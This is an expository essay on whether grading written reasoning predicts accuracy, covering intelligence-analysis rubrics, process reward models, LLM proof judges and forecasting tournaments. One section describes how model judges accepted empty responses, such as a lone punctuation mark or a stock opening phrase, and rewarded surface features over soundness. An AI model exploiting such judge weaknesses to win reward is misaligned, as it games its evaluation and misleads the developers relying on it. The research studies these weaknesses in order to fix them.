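US intelligence agencies routinely grade written reasoning. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress demanded standards for analysis, and the agencies' new central office set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Among other things, a report should describe the quality of its sources, explain its uncertainties, consider alternatives and argue clearly and logically. Government evaluators grade reports with a rubric based on these standards, rating most criteria from "poor" to "excellent".

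Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind this system: different people can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. They tested the first two, but left the third for later and found little evidence about it in earlier research. Even the rubric's criterion "Makes accurate judgments and assessments" doesn't measure accuracy. Graders mark it as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, which describes how firmly a report commits itself. That is about all a grader can assess before the outcome is known.

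In Marcoci and colleagues' first experiment, 41 postgraduate students graded 27 reports on made-up intelligence problems, with three students grading each one. The reliability of their grades was .29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their scores correlated only .29 with ratings from people who knew the problems well. In the second experiment, another 36 students spent 45 minutes grading a practice report in small groups before they started. Reliability and the correlation with the experts both rose to .61. But the reliability figure comes from ten reports, and its margin of error runs from below zero to .89. The researchers found that training made a negligible difference for graders working alone.

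Training helped the students agree more on whether a report explained its uncertainties and considered alternatives. But they still disagreed substantially about whether it used clear logic, the criterion closest to soundness.

In a larger follow-up, 15 raters with experience of marking essays scored 64 reports over four days, after two hours of training. A single rater's reliability was .37, which is poor by the usual guidelines. The average of three raters reached .61, which counts as good, and the average of all 15 reached .90. A standard formula gives roughly this pattern. If one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

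$$R_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

With $r = .366$ and $k = 15$, this comes to .90. Averaging works because one rater's harshness offsets another's generosity, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters share. Some of these raters suspected that the rubric caused such a mistake. They complained that it rewarded headings and neatly separated information even when the content was weak, and that a report could score very well without answering the question.

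So a small panel of people can grade reasoning consistently. Prose reports make it harder to establish how well the panel can tell sound reasoning from unsound, because its grades could only be compared with other people's opinions. Mathematics allows a stricter test, since whether a step is wrong doesn't usually depend on who is judging it.

### Finding the first wrong step

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. A judge must name the earliest wrong step in each solution or declare it free of errors. If $a$ is the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ its accuracy on clean ones, the score is

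$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

usually multiplied by 100. A judge that approves everything has $b = 1$ but $a = 0$, so it scores zero.

Even the people who labeled ProcessBench's solutions found this hard, despite their doctoral-level training in mathematics. They hesitated so much when unsure of the right approach that the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers also dropped any solution unless three of at most five labelers agreed on it. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so ProcessBench leaves out many of the cases that divide experts.

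The labels also show that a judge can't infer sound steps from a right answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest set, which comes from Olympiad-level competitions.

In a December 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, the best process reward model (PRM) averaged 56.5. GPT-4o, then a leading general model, averaged 61.9, and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, reached 87.9. Zheng and colleagues suggest that general models do better because they can reason about a step in writing before judging it.

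These scores depended heavily on how hard the problems were. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time solve 80 recent competition problems, most of which called for a proof or another open-ended answer. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps in the solutions, and counted a step as correct only if it was also properly supported. The PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. Three judges tested on both benchmarks show the decline (on ProcessBench, the general models answered each item eight times and the majority answer counted).

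| Judge | ProcessBench, grade-school problems | ProcessBench, hardest problems | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B (a PRM) | 70.8 | 21.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (general model) | 76.2 | 52.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (general model) | 82.9 | 43.0 | 2.5 |

Weak judges usually failed by being too lenient. They approved almost all the correct steps, but also almost all the wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of this leniency to training data. A failed solution often contains many correct steps before its first error, so a process reward model sees far more correct steps than wrong ones and learns to approve steps that look plausible.

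Polling the judge repeatedly did not help much either. When Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from one small model, its score barely changed. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its score for labeling individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Repeated runs of one model, unlike a panel of people, tend to miss the same errors. For a similar reason, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it circular to evaluate a trained model with the same family of judge that set its reward.

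By late 2026 the strongest general models were close to the maximum score on ProcessBench's easier problems. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was given the reference solution. It found the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and correctly accepted 97 of 100 error-free ones, for an $F_1$ of about 91. But o1-mini had scored 93 and 89 on the same two sets of problems in 2024 without a reference solution. Nine of Claude's 15 misses were one step away from the labeled error, so some of the remaining gap may be disagreement about where an error begins.

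Cheaper judges, which developers may prefer for grading millions of responses, are much weaker. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two small general models on flawed solutions only. The models found the first error in about half of the grade-school solutions and a third of the hardest ones. PRMs have also improved slowly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from the same 2025 series as the model that did poorly on Hard2Verify, was still the strongest overall in its comparison.

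### Judging whole proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already graded. The weakest judge scored 76.6% and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%, where each score is the average of the judge's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones.

A judge that is 87.7% accurate can still approve more invalid proofs than valid ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs for hard problems and only 100 are valid. If the judge is right 87.7% of the time about both valid and invalid proofs, it accepts about 88 valid proofs and 111 invalid ones.

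Naik and colleagues found two common ways in which judges let errors through. Sometimes a judge repeated the flawed argument and endorsed it. At other times it supplied a missing justification itself and passed the proof as if the proof had included it. Telling judges to be strict and go step by step led them to reject valid proofs, and lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by as much as 27 percentage points.

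Judging worked better with a set of instructions that each targeted a different kind of weakness, such as a misused theorem or a gap in the logic. The system made 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On one set of proofs, this raised a small model's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Voting helped in this case because the checks covered different weaknesses.

A reference solution also helps. When given one, the best cheap judges in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) were statistically no worse than frontier models at deciding whether a proof passed, probably because they had less to work out for themselves. On graduate-level graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) found only moderate to substantial agreement between a model judge and human experts, and suggests that the judge may have missed subtle errors in definitions.

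### Judges that respond to appearances

Some model judges accept responses that contain no reasoning at all. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges from 2025 or earlier a question, the correct answer and an empty response, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution. The judges only had to decide whether the response matched the correct answer. On some tests, the worst judges accepted these responses about 80% of the time, while others almost never did. Training can fix this weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained new judges with 20,000 extra examples of empty opening sentences labeled as wrong, and these judges rejected nearly all the empty responses while still agreeing closely with human graders.

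Wrong proofs that resemble correct ones are harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), small models with a detailed rubric tended to look for expected elements, such as the name of a theorem, and might award two points out of three for a part that deserved none. Frontier models used the rubric as extra information and still judged whether the proof was sound. The small models' mistake resembles the box-ticking that the intelligence raters complained about. PRMs may have a related problem, since *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two of them ignored harmless rewording but were inconsistent at catching faulty logic.

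Shao and colleagues' proof judge could give the right score for bad reasons, and the same problem arises when judges compare two responses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, gave 19 models pairs of responses that human experts had already compared. The researchers broke the experts' explanations of their preferences into separate points. Each model chose the better response and listed its reasons, and another model counted how many of the experts' points that list included.

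In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response the experts preferred. The o3 model checked the lengths and pointed out that the other response never mentioned the name, and it matched three of the experts' four points. The o3-mini model matched none of the four. It gave credit for the emoji and for a heading that said the ads were under 100 characters.

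Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini found only around half as many of the experts' points. Even the best models found about 40% of them. This measure is a little harsh, because a model gets no credit for a real flaw that the experts overlooked. But accepting a response's own description of its length is a mistake whether or not the experts noticed it. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge to get both the verdict and the reasons right, its share of matching reasons rose from 25% to 37%.

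When a judge compares two responses, it often reaches the right verdict for bad reasons, partly because guessing picks the better response half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often chose the correct response but gave a flawed critique, whereas they seldom solved problems on a standard mathematics test through invalid reasoning. A judge's share of right verdicts can therefore overstate how well it evaluates responses.

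*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) shows that the way an explanation looks may reveal little about whether its reasoning is sound. The study used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in a plain version and a version with a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but didn't change the correct answer. Thirty-eight models attempted each version five times, both with and without a request for a full explanation. Another model graded the responses using the worked solutions. The results below cover only the attempts in which the models had to explain their answers.

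| Share of responses | Plain version | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The red herring made the reasoning wrong more often but left it nearly as coherent. With the red herring, 84.6% of responses were coherent and only 49.1% were right, so at least 35% were coherent and wrong, compared with at least about 24% for the plain version. A judge that rewarded complete, coherent explanations would have given responses to the two versions almost the same scores.

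Akimitsu did not test whether judges without the worked solutions would miss these errors. A capable judge might catch many of them by solving the problems itself, which is the kind of outside check the study recommends, along with an answer key or a deliberately altered version of the problem. The models that made the errors seem not to have detected the red herrings. If anything, they rated the problems containing them as slightly easier, and models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others.

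### When checking is easier than solving

People often argue that a judge doesn't have to be as good as the solver, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, for example, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Hard2Verify, by Pandit and colleagues, gives some support for this. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own solutions, they usually labeled a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But beating the solver's share is a low bar, because a judge that approved every step would match it without catching any errors.

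The reply is strongest where a judge can use a check that doesn't depend on how the reasoning sounds. A calculator can confirm arithmetic, and software can confirm that every line of a proof in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a claim cites a source, the judge can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. In the flour problem, a calculator would expose the false multiplication in the fluent response.

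Most reasoning isn't written as formal proof. Naik and colleagues note that software still struggles to translate ordinary written proofs, which are varied and ambiguous, into formal ones. Without a translation, the judge has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. In one Hard2Verify solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases but dealt with only one of them, and a fairly strong judge passed the step. Every step after an early false assertion can also be valid on its own terms. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that such an error may be completely invisible on the surface.

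Forecasts and policy advice are also hard to judge because every part of an argument can pass inspection while the choice of evidence remains open to dispute. Suppose one forecaster writes that 12 of the last 20 ceasefires in a region collapsed within a year, and so puts the chance of collapse at 60%. Another considers only the five ceasefires that had peacekeepers, of which one collapsed, and says 20%. A judge can confirm the sources, counts and arithmetic in both arguments, but this does not show which set of ceasefires is the better basis for the forecast, and the forecasts differ only because of that choice. A judge of mathematics can consult a reference solution. The closest equivalent for a forecast is the outcome, and once that is known, a developer can score the forecast directly.

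## Does better-rated reasoning go with more accurate answers?

Testing the second premise requires many examples of rated reasoning whose answers were later checked. Such evidence is scarce for the intelligence reports that agencies grade under Directive 203. Forecasting tournaments provide much more of it, because many forecasters explain their predictions in writing and the outcomes are known within months.

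### Sixty patterns in forecasters' explanations

Karvetski and colleagues used explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They kept the first explanation each forecaster gave for each yes-or-no question and dropped any under ten words, which left 55,463 explanations with a median length of 35 words.

GPT-4o read each explanation along with the question and the forecast, and looked for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past cases to work out how often similar events happen, or reducing a complex situation to something simple. It scored each pattern 0 if absent, 1 if partial or mixed, and 2 if clear. The researchers had taken the patterns from forecasting practice and the psychology of judgment, and predicted in advance which ones would go with accuracy.

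They then fitted a formula that weighted the patterns to predict accuracy, and tested it on data they had held back. For a single forecast, accuracy meant how much better its Brier score was than that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts. For a forecaster, it meant average performance over a season, compared with other people who answered the same questions. The formula's scores correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters. Scores from older methods of text analysis, such as counting words from different categories, correlated at .06 and .39.

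Accurate forecasters tended to rely on verifiable facts, reason about concrete circumstances and consider how much time was left before the question closed. Their explanations also matched their forecasts, so someone who called an event unlikely gave it a low probability. Inaccurate forecasters more often relied on gut feeling and vague generalities, oversimplified, cited only evidence for their favored outcome and expressed extreme confidence. Of the 36 patterns with a statistically clear link to accuracy, 34 went in the predicted direction. One exception was complaining that a situation was too complex to forecast, which went with slightly better accuracy.

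This is good evidence that written reasoning carries information about accuracy, but the pattern score differs from an ordinary rating. GPT-4o was given the probability as well as the explanation, and the pattern with the largest positive weight was the match between them. The weights were also fitted to known outcomes, which a developer who wants to reward reasoning because no answers are available can't do.

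The developer could use weights from another setting, though. Karvetski and colleagues applied their weights unchanged to 42,809 explanations from a later study with different forecasters and questions, and the correlations were .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters. GPT-4o might have remembered how the tournament's events turned out, but it could not have remembered the later study's outcomes, because those questions resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended.

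### Why poor forecasts are easier to spot

The link between the pattern score and accuracy was much stronger at the bottom of the scale. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. The lowest group did worse than the local crowd by an average of 0.13 Brier points, and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy improved by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. For forecasters, accuracy kept rising further up the scale, but it again improved most across the bottom third.

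The scoring rule probably explains part of this. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and the crowd puts it at 25%. A forecaster who says 20% beats the crowd by 0.0025 on average, while one who says 90% loses to it by about 0.49. Unless the crowd is badly wrong, terrible reasoning can therefore worsen a forecaster's score far more than excellent reasoning can improve it.

Another likely reason is that one serious flaw can spoil a forecast, but avoiding flaws doesn't supply missing information. Someone who ignores all contrary evidence will often be wrong. Two people who both weigh the evidence carefully may still know different things or have different luck, and a short explanation may not show either difference.

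### What human raters rewarded

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a separate platform made their own forecasts, then read some of these explanations for the same questions as tips. They rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. Their average ratings correlated only .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with .23 for the pattern score on the same 5,190 explanations.

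The ratings correlated .62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), but length correlated only −.03 with the accuracy of these forecasts. The raters generally liked the patterns that went with accuracy and disliked the ones that went with inaccuracy, but they gave them the wrong weights. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast when Karvetski and colleagues considered all the patterns and length together, yet it had almost no effect on the ratings.

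Disagreement among the raters explains little of the weak link between ratings and accuracy. Any two raters' scores correlated only about .33, but each explanation had about 11 ratings on average. The formula for averaging raters puts the reliability of an 11-rating average at about .84. As a group, the raters were consistently measuring something that had little to do with accuracy.

The comparison with the pattern score was not entirely fair to the human raters, who did not see the probabilities and whose ratings had not been tuned to outcomes. In the later study, participants rated how helpful an explanation was for updating their own forecasts. These ratings correlated .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly more than the pattern score did, though length was still the best single predictor of the ratings. Across forecasters, human ratings correlated .40 with accuracy in the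 tournament and .33 in the later study. The pattern score had a higher correlation both times, although the difference in the tournament was not statistically clear.

### Which habits go with right answers in language models

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked for similar links in reasoning traces. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 small open models on six sets of questions, three of which included images. Some of the models had training in long reasoning and others did not. GPT-4o marked whether each trace showed each of nine behaviors, such as correcting an earlier step. The researchers then calculated each behavior's lift:

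$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

If models are right in 70% of the traces where they correct themselves and in 60% of the others, self-correction has a lift of 10 percentage points.

Reasoning models corrected themselves in 21–55% of traces, depending on the questions, compared with 3–15% for the other models. They also tested more hypotheses and expressed more uncertainty. These behaviors make a trace look thoughtful, but they had the lowest lifts on text questions. Confidence calibration (the model's confidence matches the strength of its reasoning) and knowledge alignment (the model applies the right facts and concepts) had the highest. Reasoning models showed these two behaviors only slightly more often than other models on most of the text questions, and sometimes less often.

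The table below gives the lifts in percentage points. Its last two columns compare traces that answer the same mathematics question.

| Behavior | Lift, text questions | Lift, image questions | Same question, reasoning model | Same question, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +80 | +72 | +31 | +52 |
| Knowledge alignment | +80 | +54 | +60 | +73 |
| Self-correction | +12 | +20 | +27 | +8 |
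| Hypothesis testing | +1 | +1 | +5 | +3 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −14 | −16 | +1 | −9 |

The lift for calibration is almost certainly too high. GPT-4o was shown the right answer and had to mark whether the trace reached it in the same reply as it rated calibration. On text questions, it called 85% of the right traces calibrated but only 0.6% of the wrong ones. A well-calibrated reasoner should be wrong more often than these figures imply, sometimes after expressing doubt and sometimes despite good grounds for confidence. GPT-4o probably treated a wrong answer as a sign of poor calibration.

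Nyandwi and colleagues counter that calibration reflects more than correctness, since it appeared in only 3% of lucky guesses on text questions, compared with 96% of traces with sound reasoning. But GPT-4o also decided which traces were lucky guesses, again knowing the answer. The knowledge alignment label is a little more independent of correctness, because 15% of wrong traces received it.

Hard questions cause both doubt and errors, a separate problem that the comparisons within one question address. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones, and expresses doubt on 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, but doubt makes no difference to accuracy on any given question. Out of 100 easy and 100 hard questions, the model gets 50 of the 100 doubtful answers right and 80 of the 100 confident ones. Doubt then has a lift of −30 points, even though it causes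 none of the errors.

To remove this effect, Nyandwi and colleagues had small models answer each of 250 mathematics questions eight times, and compared the traces that showed a behavior with those that didn't. In the reasoning model, expressing uncertainty was no longer associated with lower accuracy. Calibration kept a large advantage, but GPT-4o still had access to the answers. A trace may also become more confident because the reasoning is already going well, in which case the confidence doesn't cause the success.

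Self-correction is harder to interpret because it is both a sign of an earlier mistake and a way to repair it. Among traces in which GPT-4o detected some failure, the share ending in the right answer was 39 percentage points higher for those with self-correction. Reasoning models were also more accurate than the others on four of the six sets of questions, partly because they recovered from more mistakes. The low lifts show that counting such habits in a trace is a poor way to judge whether its answer is right, but given these results, they don't show that training has taught the models useless habits.

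### Better evidence without better forecasts

AI forecasters offer a closer parallel to the human tournament. *WorldReasoner* gives a model a question about a past event, a pretend date and access only to articles published before that date. It compares several ways of working and leaves out questions whose answers a model might have learned in training. Some conditions required the model to build a causal graph, a diagram of dated events and how they affect one another. Only some conditions included search.

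| Condition | Accuracy | Key events recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no graph | 58.7% | not measured |
| Graph only | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search only | 68.8% | not measured |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |

The last column shows how many of the five most important events, as judged in hindsight, appeared in the model's graph. Models recovered twice as many when they could search. Because this could be measured only for graphs, it is unclear whether building one helped models find events that search alone would have missed. All six models were less accurate when they had to search and build a graph than when they only searched.

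Although requiring graphs made forecasts worse overall, correct forecasts tended to have better graphs than incorrect ones. When models used both search and graphs, their correct forecasts recovered 10.8% of the key events and their incorrect ones 8.0%. Of the sources cited in correct forecasts, 63% also appeared in the evidence collected after the event, compared with 48% for incorrect ones.

The hindsight standard may exaggerate this link. A model that knew the outcome chose the key events by how much they had made that outcome more or less likely. A forecaster who favored the correct outcome for any reason would be more likely to mention the events that supported it. Recovering the events also did not guarantee weighing them well. On the day before questions resolved, GPT-4o recovered 12.6% of key events and Gemini 3 Pro recovered 13.3%, but GPT-4o's accuracy was 67% and Gemini's was 80%.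 The pathologists who rated tissue well but predicted survival poorly also had trouble weighing what they saw.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Other evidence comes from checking the reasoning behind correct answers. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) analyzed 10,734 reasoning traces from three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The questions covered arithmetic, science and facts that a model had to combine from several sources. Three larger models scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8.

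By this standard, between 50% and 69% of the right answers, depending on the model, came with flawed reasoning. One illustrative response calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying by 0.2 instead of 0.15. It then gets the product wrong and arrives at the right answer, 12, because the two errors cancel, as they did in the lucky flour response.

The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off of 0.8, which Advani chose as a compromise between missing flaws and raising false alarms. A four-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.80 and passes. The result also covers only small models, which make more mistakes than current leading ones.

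Even an accurate figure of this kind would not refute the second premise, because it covers only right answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the reasoning is flawed in 35 of the 60 right answers (58%) and 38 of the 40 wrong ones. The model is then right in 25 of the 27 cases with sound reasoning (93%) and 35 of the 73 with flawed reasoning (48%). The reasoning score would predict accuracy well even though most right answers had flawed reasoning. If 58% of the wrong answers also had flawed reasoning, the score would not help predict accuracy.

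Like the labels in ProcessBench, the finding shows that a model can reach a right answer through unsound reasoning. A model can also be right because it remembers the answer. In *WorldReasoner*, GPT-5.4 answered 69% of all the questions correctly without any tools, but only 53% of those left after the researchers removed the ones it might have learned about in training.

### Checking claims against a puzzle

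The clearest evidence for a link between well-structured reasoning and correctness comes from logic puzzles. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four large reasoning models 21 kinds of grid puzzle. They split each reasoning trace into claims, such as which number belongs in a cell, and mapped which claims led to which others. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle, so no judge's impression of the writing affected whether a claim counted as true.

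They also measured how focused each trace was. Imagine that the logic starts in equal amounts at the trace's opening claims and flows along the links between claims. If the flow spreads thinly over many claims, the trace is diffuse. The measure is

$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the trace, $|C^*|$ is the smallest number of claims that states the solution, and $H$ measures how widely the flow spreads. If the flow is even across all the claims, $H$ equals $\log|V|$ and the efficiency $\eta$ is 0. If it is as concentrated as an even flow through only $|C^*|$ claims, $\eta$ is 1.

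More efficient traces contained a larger share of true claims and went further before their first error, so a judge who could recognize efficiency would have a useful sign of sound reasoning. The human raters were impressed by length, which had no significant correlation with efficiency. Across models, longer responses did not bring higher accuracy either. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 both solved 43.8% of the puzzles, although Kimi's responses were more than 50% longer, and GPT-5 solved 54.3% with the shortest responses of the four models.

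The link is between the structure of a trace and the truth of the claims in it, which doesn't show that focused traces reach the right answer more often. In an example from Berdoz and colleagues, the same model solves the same puzzle twice, once with a focused trace and once with a diffuse one. Puzzles also suit this kind of measurement unusually well because they contain all the information needed to solve them. A forecaster has to choose which past cases to use, and could argue with equal focus from the wrong ones.

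### What a correlation can buy

A developer can use a reasoning score without training a model on it, by generating several responses and keeping the best-rated ones. The benefit is easy to estimate if ratings and accuracy both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relation. The average member of the top half of a bell curve lies 0.80 standard deviations above the overall average. If the score's validity is $r$, keeping the better-rated half of the responses therefore raises average accuracy by

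$$0.80 \times r$$

standard deviations. Applied to the forecasting results, this gives the following gains.

| Reasoning score | Validity (r) | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of single forecasts, tournament | .07 | 0.06 |
| Human ratings of single forecasts, later study | .19 | 0.15 |
| Pattern score for single forecasts, tournament | .19 | 0.15 |
| Pattern score for forecasters, tournament | .51 | 0.41 |

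Where a track record exists, it predicts a forecaster's accuracy over a season better than the pattern score does. When Karvetski and colleagues compared adjacent seasons, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated .70 with their accuracy in the next, which would give a gain of 0.56. The pattern score correlated .55 in the same comparison. For single forecasts, however, the pattern score was slightly more informative than past accuracy (.16 against .13).

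If accuracy keeps rising with the score, stricter selection should improve accuracy more. The best-rated of ten responses scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so at a validity of .19 its expected accuracy is 0.29 standard deviations above average. In the tournament, however, accuracy barely rose over the top two-thirds of single forecasts. Most of the benefit therefore came from discarding the worst-rated forecasts, and stricter selection would have added little.

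Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the ten or twenty with the best scores and combined them into a group forecast. Choosing forecasts by the score of each single explanation helped little, especially when they combined forecasts by taking the median, which already limits the influence of extreme forecasts. Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy or by their average pattern score over the season worked better. A developer who already combines many responses by majority vote might likewise gain little from discarding the worst-reasoned ones.

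### Why the correlation does not settle what a reward will do

Unlike selection, a reward changes what a model writes. If human raters set the reward, a model could get a higher reward by writing longer explanations, even though length had almost no relation to the accuracy of single forecasts in the tournament. If ratings were related to accuracy because raters liked facts, that relation could weaken as length accounted for more of the rating.

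A correlation can also understate how useful a reward would be. If every student in a class checks their work, checking can't correlate with their grades, but teaching it to a class that never checks might help a lot. Only 19% of the tournament's explanations used statistical reasoning, so a model that learned to use it well on every question might improve by more than the correlations suggest. But if a habit only accompanies success, as growing confidence may when a trace is going well, teaching it won't make answers more accurate.

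Nyandwi and colleagues tried changing the habits by telling a small reasoning model to express doubt at every step. On the same set of mathematics problems where unprompted doubt had made no difference to accuracy within a question, the instruction raised the share of traces expressing doubt from 55% to 98%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On a second set of mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%.

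Telling the model to match its confidence to its reasoning, apply the right concepts and notice missing information raised accuracy to 90.6% and 62.0% on the same two sets. Neither instruction had a statistically clear effect on a harder set of science questions. The improvement on the first two sets suggests that some habits with high lifts are worth encouraging, but it doesn't show which ones. On the first set, the share of calibrated traces rose only from 59% to 62%, and GPT-4o would probably have found more of them anyway because more of the answers were right.

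## What happened when forecasters were scored on reasoning instead of results

To test whether rewarding good reasoning makes people more accurate, researchers have to randomly assign some people to that reward and others to a reward for being right. Chang and colleagues did this in the last season of the geopolitical forecasting tournament that Karvetski and colleagues later studied. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 forecasters estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They could explain their forecasts in writing and revise them until a question closed. Almost all had finished college, and 39% had taken part the year before.

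All the forecasters first took the same 90-minute online course. Its guidelines, known by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, included looking for comparison classes, adjusting forecasts as time passes, reviewing past mistakes and spending effort where it is most likely to help. They also covered politics, such as what powerful people want and which rules constrain institutions.

The researchers then randomly assigned each forecaster to a scoring method. They told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible, using any method. They told the process group that they would be scored on the quality of their forecasting process, and that bad luck on a question could not lower their scores. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally. About a third of each group worked alone and the rest worked in teams, but teamwork did not noticeably change the effect of the scoring method.

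### What the process score rewarded

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from activity measures that had correlated with accuracy in three earlier seasons. These were web links per explanation, forecasts per question, clicks on news stories and the number of "key comments", which were explanations that forecasters marked as especially useful. Each measure had equal weight, and forecasters in teams were scored on a few more.

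The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated the usefulness of the key comments from 1 to 5. Karvetski and colleagues later found that ratings of this kind were only weakly related to the accuracy of single forecasts. The raters did not see the writer's probability, so a comment could earn a high rating even if the forecast was poor.

Half of the score measured work habits, and the other half measured how good the reasoning looked to informed readers. The experiment tested the two together, so it cannot show what effect either would have had alone.

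### Accuracy under each reward

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts of everyone in a group each day and scored the average against what happened. The Brier scores below are on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better.

| Group | Brier score of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Outcome, without the training course | 0.269 |

On yes-or-no questions, a group that always gave the right answer a probability of 63% would score 0.277, and one that always gave it 59% would score 0.330. The process and outcome groups differed by 0.23 standard deviations of the scores across questions, and the process and hybrid groups differed by 0.15. Both differences are modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

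For individual forecasters, the gap between process and outcome was only about 0.018 points, and it was no longer statistically clear when the researchers measured errors without squaring them. Averaging can widen a gap like this. If $o$ is the outcome (1 or 0) and $\bar p$ is the average of $n$ forecasts $p_i$, then

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

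The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the amount they disagree. For example, if two people say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.10, but their averaged forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. Process forecasters may have done worse as a group partly because they disagreed less, as we would expect if they were all trying to follow the same guidelines. This is only an inference from the two gaps, which weight questions and days differently.

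Chang and colleagues expected the process group to be more accurate at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes, and the outcome group to be more accurate later, after learning what worked. Only the second prediction came true among individual forecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Individual hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as the outcome group throughout. In the averaged forecasts, the outcome group's lead over the process group also grew between the time each question opened and the time it closed.

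Forecasters scored on reasoning also learned how every question ended, so knowing the results cannot alone explain why the group scored on results did better. The reasoning group received no accuracy scores during the season and had no reason to care about them.

### Good habits and the reward for them

Forecasters could tick which guidelines they had used for each forecast. According to the study's *Appendix*, they ticked 1.6 on average, and in all three groups those who ticked more were more accurate. Each extra guideline was associated with a 0.04 standard deviation improvement in accuracy. But process forecasters were about 0.10 standard deviations less accurate than outcome forecasters who ticked the same number. Even if using the guidelines caused all of the improvement associated with them, process forecasters would have needed to use two or three more per forecast to match the outcome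 forecasters' accuracy.

Among people given the same reward, those who followed a better process therefore also tended to be more accurate, as the second premise requires. But rewarding process still led to less accurate forecasts than rewarding accuracy did.

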